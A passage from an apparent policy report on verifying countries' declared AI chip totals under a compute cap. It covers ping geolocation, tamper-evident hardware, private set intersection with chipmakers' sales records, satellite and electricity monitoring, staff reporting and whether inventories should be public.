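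Inspecting the chip more closely may not reveal whether it was sabotaged. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to detect sabotage introduced during a chip's design or manufacture. It concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Software updates can't repair this kind of sabotage once the chip is in use.

### Checking location from a distance

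Signal delays can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 600 km away, or about 400 km if the signal went through ordinary optical fibre. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It locates whichever device holds the chip's cryptographic key, though, so a computer with a copied key could reply from the declared site.

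In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a report on using such checks to catch chip smugglers. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It finds that only physical inspections and pings are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

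The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. But Feldgoise described serious limitations of pings, and CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of physical inspections.

A smuggling case described by CNAS shows why checks must be repeatable. The smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An inspector who visited only before the shipment would have found every chip in place.

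These findings only partly apply to a national declaration. An export official mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, which a rough location can often show. A verifier needs to know which country's total the chip belongs to, and preferably which site it is at. Singapore and the data centres around Johor Bahru in Malaysia are about 25 km apart, which changes a fibre ping by a quarter of a millisecond. Ordinary network delays could easily hide that difference, so inspectors would have to visit the site.

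US law may soon require some location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to detect illegal diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement and let it choose between methods such as pings and periodic audits (Rehman 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman argues that audits at regular intervals would give operators time to move evidence, and that inspections should be random or come at very short notice.

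The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

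On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three under consideration in November. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill. Even if it does, the act would be of limited use for a compute declaration, because the committee's version covers only chips that go to foreign countries or move within them. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States or those Huawei makes in China.

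### Secure chips or guarded buildings

Researchers disagree about how much a verification system should rely on the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie favour a dedicated security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. States could start from open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or design a new processor together and justify each design choice to one another.

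If states couldn't agree on one design, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the outputs didn't match. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they consider bearable.

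Secure chips could report continuously without inspectors, but they will take time to arrive. Ansari rates hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most tend to be the least mature. Billing records and rough power measurements are available now, while meters that count a chip's operations still require research. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that such mechanisms may have to withstand tampering by states while protecting the privacy of the chips' owners.

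Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would instead put separate devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But the devices are meant to reveal undeclared work on known chips. They don't count chips, and they rely on guards to make sure no cable bypasses them.

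Cankaya's MIRI paper proposes a larger system that includes such devices but places the least trust in chips. Each side would treat any processor it hasn't made at home as untrusted, even after an inspection. The system relies first on guards, cameras and controls on who enters the building, with seals, PUFs and signing keys as a further layer. It could be added to existing data centres in weeks or months, and would ideally cost less than 1% of the price of the hardware it monitors.

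A state that only has to stay under a cap probably doesn't need all of this. Cankaya designed the system to check what every chip is doing, which requires constant monitoring, whereas inspectors can count chips on occasional surprise visits. Cankaya's decision not to rely on chip keys alone still makes sense for an inventory. An inspector can see that a chip exists, then use its key to check quickly whether it is on the list. If the key is compromised, the verifier still has the count.

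No layer has to be perfect. Ansari argues that hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves signs inspectors can find, because no hardware can resist every attack by a state. Cankaya points out that a state trying to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The real figure could be much lower, because a state that controls the building might defeat several checks in the same way.

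### What the checks reveal to the verifier

Hardware checks can give away information that the sealed inventory was supposed to protect:

| Check | What it could reveal about D |
|---|---|
| Certificate | The chip's model and, with sales records, its original buyer |
| Firmware report | Which security updates D has not installed |
| Ping | The chip's approximate location, and when it is off |
| Seal | How often D opens its cabinets, and so perhaps how often its chips fail |
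| Power or performance readings | What kind of work D's chips are doing |

Pings from one server show only that a chip is within a certain distance. With several servers, the verifier can compare the distances and narrow down the area. If the chip only has to be somewhere in the host state, the agreement could limit the verifier to a server whose results show only whether it is there. Frequent pings would also reveal operating patterns. If 5,000 of D's chips stopped responding for a week, the verifier could infer a power shortage or a large repair.

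Power and performance readings would reveal the most about an operator's work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Those tests were done in co-operative conditions, and an operator might be able to disguise its work. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and power. An inventory check needs none of these readings, so the agreement should bar the verifier from collecting them.

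D can also limit what information leaves the building. In Cankaya's design, sensors that detect hidden transmissions send the verifier only an alarm. D's server could handle attestations similarly, checking the firmware version inside the zero-knowledge proof and releasing only a pass or fail. It could send a month's results together, so the verifier wouldn't learn which chips were off on a particular day. Location checks can't wait that long, because they depend on the exact time of each reply. A timing device inside the building could measure the delays and report only whether each chip was close enough, but both sides would have to trust it.

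## How can missing chips be found when the inventory is sealed?

Suppose the example country leaves out a sixth operator, F, whose 250,000 H100e put the true total above the cap. Every check on the sealed list still succeeds, because none of them involves F's chips. The five entries open correctly, the range proof shows that they add up to less than the cap, and every chip that inspectors test at a listed site has an entry.

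Scher notes that monitoring how chips are used gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI comes to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of enforcement do. If the search fails, inspectors will monitor only the compute that owners choose to show.

### Fewer people can notice a gap

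Outsiders have found signs of missing AI chips by comparing records that two parties kept separately. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. That gap gave investigators a reason to look, though it doesn't prove smuggling, since some of the chips could have been in storage.

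Sealing a declaration prevents most outsiders from checking it against other evidence. If the country published a list of sites, an operator might notice that the list omitted a data centre to which it had just lost a customer. Journalists could compare the list with building permits, and analysts with satellite images. If the country publishes only the root of a Merkle tree, none of them can tell whether a particular site is on the list. The verifier is then the only outsider able to look for gaps, and it may prefer to keep quiet about one, for example to protect a trade deal with the host state.

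### A state may not know what it has

A declaration can be incomplete even if the government is honest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. First, it collected indictments and news reports that together alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this figure to a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two. Its range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected,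 which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10% and 80%.

Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, but the government may not have a full record of them. Many passed through small dealers, and their owners have a reason to keep them off any list the United States might see. If the government relied on companies to report their chips, its total could be hundreds of thousands of H100e too low. The example country's declared total is 200,000 H100e below its cap, so an undercount of even 290,000 would mean the country was over the cap.

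An agreement could exempt owners who declare smuggled chips from punishment. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored sites.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The chips used remotely are in other countries, so they would belong in those countries' declarations.

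### Comparing sales with a sealed list

The most useful check on omissions relies on records that the host state doesn't control, such as a chip maker's list of the chips it has sold. If the maker and an operator openly compared this list with the operator's declaration, they would find any undeclared chips. But the operator might see the maker's sales to other customers, and the maker would see what the operator had bought from other chip makers.

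Private set intersection lets two parties find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose a maker has sold D ten chips, numbered 4201 to 4210, and D has declared nine of them.

Both sides could simply hash their serial numbers with the same function and compare the hashes. Decentralized Thoughts (2020), a computer science blog, points out that this fails if the items are easy to guess, as a chip count is. The maker could test a competitor's serial numbers against D's hashes and learn how many of the competitor's chips D had bought. A blinding value wouldn't help, because both sides would need the same one for their hashes to match and could still use it to test guesses.

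A better method uses secret exponents. It works because (*x*³)⁵ and (*x*⁵)³ are both *x*¹⁵, so the order doesn't matter. Let the maker's secret exponent be 3 and D's be 5, and let all results wrap around at 23:

1. Both sides use the same hash function to turn each serial number into a starting number.
2. The maker raises its ten numbers to the power of 3 and sends them to D.
3. D raises these to the power of 5 and returns them in the same order.
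4. D also raises its own nine starting numbers to the power of 5 and sends them in random order.
5. The maker raises D's nine numbers to the power of 3 and looks for matches with the ten that D returned.

| Sold chip | Starting number | After the maker's exponent | After both exponents | On D's list? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4201 | 13 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| 4202 | 4 | 18 | 3 | Yes |
| 4203 | 9 | 16 | 6 | Yes |
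| 4204 | 2 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 4205 | 18 | 13 | 4 | Yes |
| 4206 | 12 | 3 | 13 | Yes |
| 4207 | 6 | 9 | 8 | No |
| 4208 | 16 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| 4209 | 3 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 4210 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Yes |

D's nine numbers arrive as 12, 3, 16, 9, 4, 18, 8, 13 and 6. The maker applies its exponent to them and gets 3, 4, 2, 16, 18, 13, 6, 12 and 9. None of these is 8, so the maker knows that D hasn't declared chip 4207 and can tell the verifier.

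D learns how many chips the maker entered, but not which ones. If D had also declared chips from other makers, this maker would see them only as numbers that matched nothing. In this small example, either side could find the other's exponent by trial and error, but real systems use much larger groups.

OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* notes that the method reveals the length of each list. If D sent 12,000 numbers and only 9,000 matched, the maker would know that D had bought about 3,000 chips elsewhere. D can prevent this by adding random entries that match nothing. OpenMined also notes that the method stays practical when there are many possible identifiers, because the parties compute only on the items in their lists.

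This exchange, unlike Pedersen commitments, could lose its secrecy if the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 affect it. Anyone who recorded the exchange and later worked out D's exponent could test guesses about every chip on D's list, so the parties should use a version based on post-quantum cryptography.

### What the comparison can miss

D knows which chips it bought, so it could enter all ten serial numbers even though its sealed inventory lists only nine. To prevent this, D must prove in zero knowledge that every number it sends comes from an entry in the inventory. The maker could also cheat by entering a competitor's serial numbers to find out what D had bought, so it should commit to its sales records in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check samples of sales data, which would help expose invented sales.

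An unmatched chip isn't always hidden. D may have sold chip 4207 to E or returned it as faulty. Comparing the maker's list with the whole national inventory would account for a sale to E without telling the maker who owns the chip now. Chips also cross borders. If a smuggler took a chip from Malaysia to China, the maker's records would still show a sale to Malaysia, so the comparison has to cover every member's inventory. Even then, an unmatched chip could be in a country that hasn't joined.

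Chipmakers often don't know who the final buyer is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia's chips can pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

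A chip can also be on both lists but no longer at the declared site. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers so that inspectors wouldn't notice the real ones were gone. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels. Requesting a signed response from the chip would also expose a dummy.

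Comparing a state's declaration with a chipmaker's sales records is least reliable when the state controls the chipmaker. China, for example, could order Huawei to omit from its sales records the same chips that China omits from its declaration. A verifier would then have to monitor production. Baker suggests monitoring what chip factories buy, inspecting the factories for undeclared machines and checking their suppliers' sales. Inspectors would also need to watch the destruction of old chips, because a state could keep chips that it reported melting down.

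### Satellite images and electricity use

A verifier can use satellites to look for undeclared sites without the host state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. In a test they cite, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container.

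F would need about 275 megawatts at 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, which would be very hard to hide at one site. But F could split its chips between 50 sites with 5,000 H100e each, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of that size.

When the verifier finds a suspicious site, it can ask the host state to open the inventory entry for that location, as in the escrow designed for North Korea, but the host then learns which site the verifier has found. Private set intersection can avoid this disclosure without a jointly secured computer if the two sides compare coordinates instead of serial numbers. The agreement would still have to limit how many locations the verifier can enter.

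Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, each cluster needs about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It also runs day and night, whereas most businesses use less power when they are closed. In a sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had such steady demand. A cluster with its own meter would therefore be easy to identify.

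An operator could hide a cluster behind the meter of a much larger electricity user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites could each hide 16 chips this way. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations within two years would take about 130 of these clusters. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The US workplace safety regulator does about 30,000 inspections a year.

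By the same reasoning, a large breach of a cap would be easier to detect than a single secret training run. F would need about 15,600 such clusters to hold its 250,000 H100e. If it spread them across the 235,000 sites, 44 random inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

These estimates assume that inspectors can trust the meter readings. This assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a company hiding chips, but a government that is itself hiding chips could falsify its utilities' records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

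Meter readings can reveal when a factory is running or how busy a business is. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice. To protect privacy, utilities could analyse the readings themselves and give inspectors only the addresses of suspicious sites.

### Confidential reports from staff

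Employees may know about chips that satellites and meters miss. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that could let staff report violations in confidence, on a narrow range of subjects. Such programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Splitting chips between many sites makes them harder to see but usually requires more people. Parshall estimates that even a 16-chip cluster needs a technician's attention about once a year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, expects reporting programmes to work well against private groups but poorly against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach people working on another government's secret project. Rewards might encourage more reports, and the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would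 pay people who report illegal chip exports.

When the inventory is sealed, a technician at F knows the data centre exists but can't tell whether it is on the list. The state could give each declared site a certificate with the hashes that link its address to the published root, and require the operator to display it. If the address had its own seal, the certificate wouldn't reveal the site's capacity. Staff who couldn't find a valid certificate would know they had something to report.

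A report might contain customers' names or other trade secrets, so a neutral body should receive it and tell the verifier only the address and the approximate number of chips. The body should also look for supporting evidence before it requests an inspection, since a rival could send false reports to disrupt a competitor.

### The case for an open list

A public list would let far more people look for omissions. Rival companies know the market well and would gain from exposing a competitor's hidden chips. Citizens could also check whether their own government was keeping its promises. If the list is sealed, they have to rely on the verifier, and officials on both sides may prefer to overlook a breach if exposing it would end the agreement.

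The main objection to a public list is that governments and companies might refuse to take part. Baker and colleagues consider confidentiality politically crucial for agreements of this kind. A public list would reveal most about small operators and Chinese companies, so they may object most strongly. It would also give operators more reason to hide their chips, so it could be easier to check but less complete. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee a complete list either, as the low response to the EU's data-centre reporting rules showed.

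The objection is strong for quantities, chip types and customers, but weak for the addresses of large sites, which outsiders can usually find already. Public scrutiny is also most useful for large sites, because journalists and analysts have little evidence about small ones.

### Publishing locations while sealing quantities

A state could publish the address of every site above 10 megawatts and seal everything else. Both of D's sites would be on the list, since they need about 22 and 55 megawatts. If an analyst found an unlisted large data centre, anyone could ask the government to explain. Rivals would learn little that they couldn't see in satellite images, and the list wouldn't need to name the sites' owners or tenants. The list wouldn't show how many chips each site held, so inspectors would still have to count them.

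The agreement's members could also publish the combined result of the sales comparisons. If makers had sold 20 million chips and the members' inventories and records of destroyed chips accounted for 19.4 million, the public would know that 600,000 were missing without seeing any operator's entry. Members would first have to check that the published figures didn't reveal any one maker's sales.

A third possibility is to publish the quantities after a delay of, say, five years. By then they would be little use to D's rivals, and the original commitment would prevent the state from adding F's chips to the old list. Officials who left F out would know that journalists could later compare the list with old satellite images and company accounts. The state could keep addresses and tenants sealed for longer at sites that serve its armed forces, but it could also hide chips most easily at those sites.
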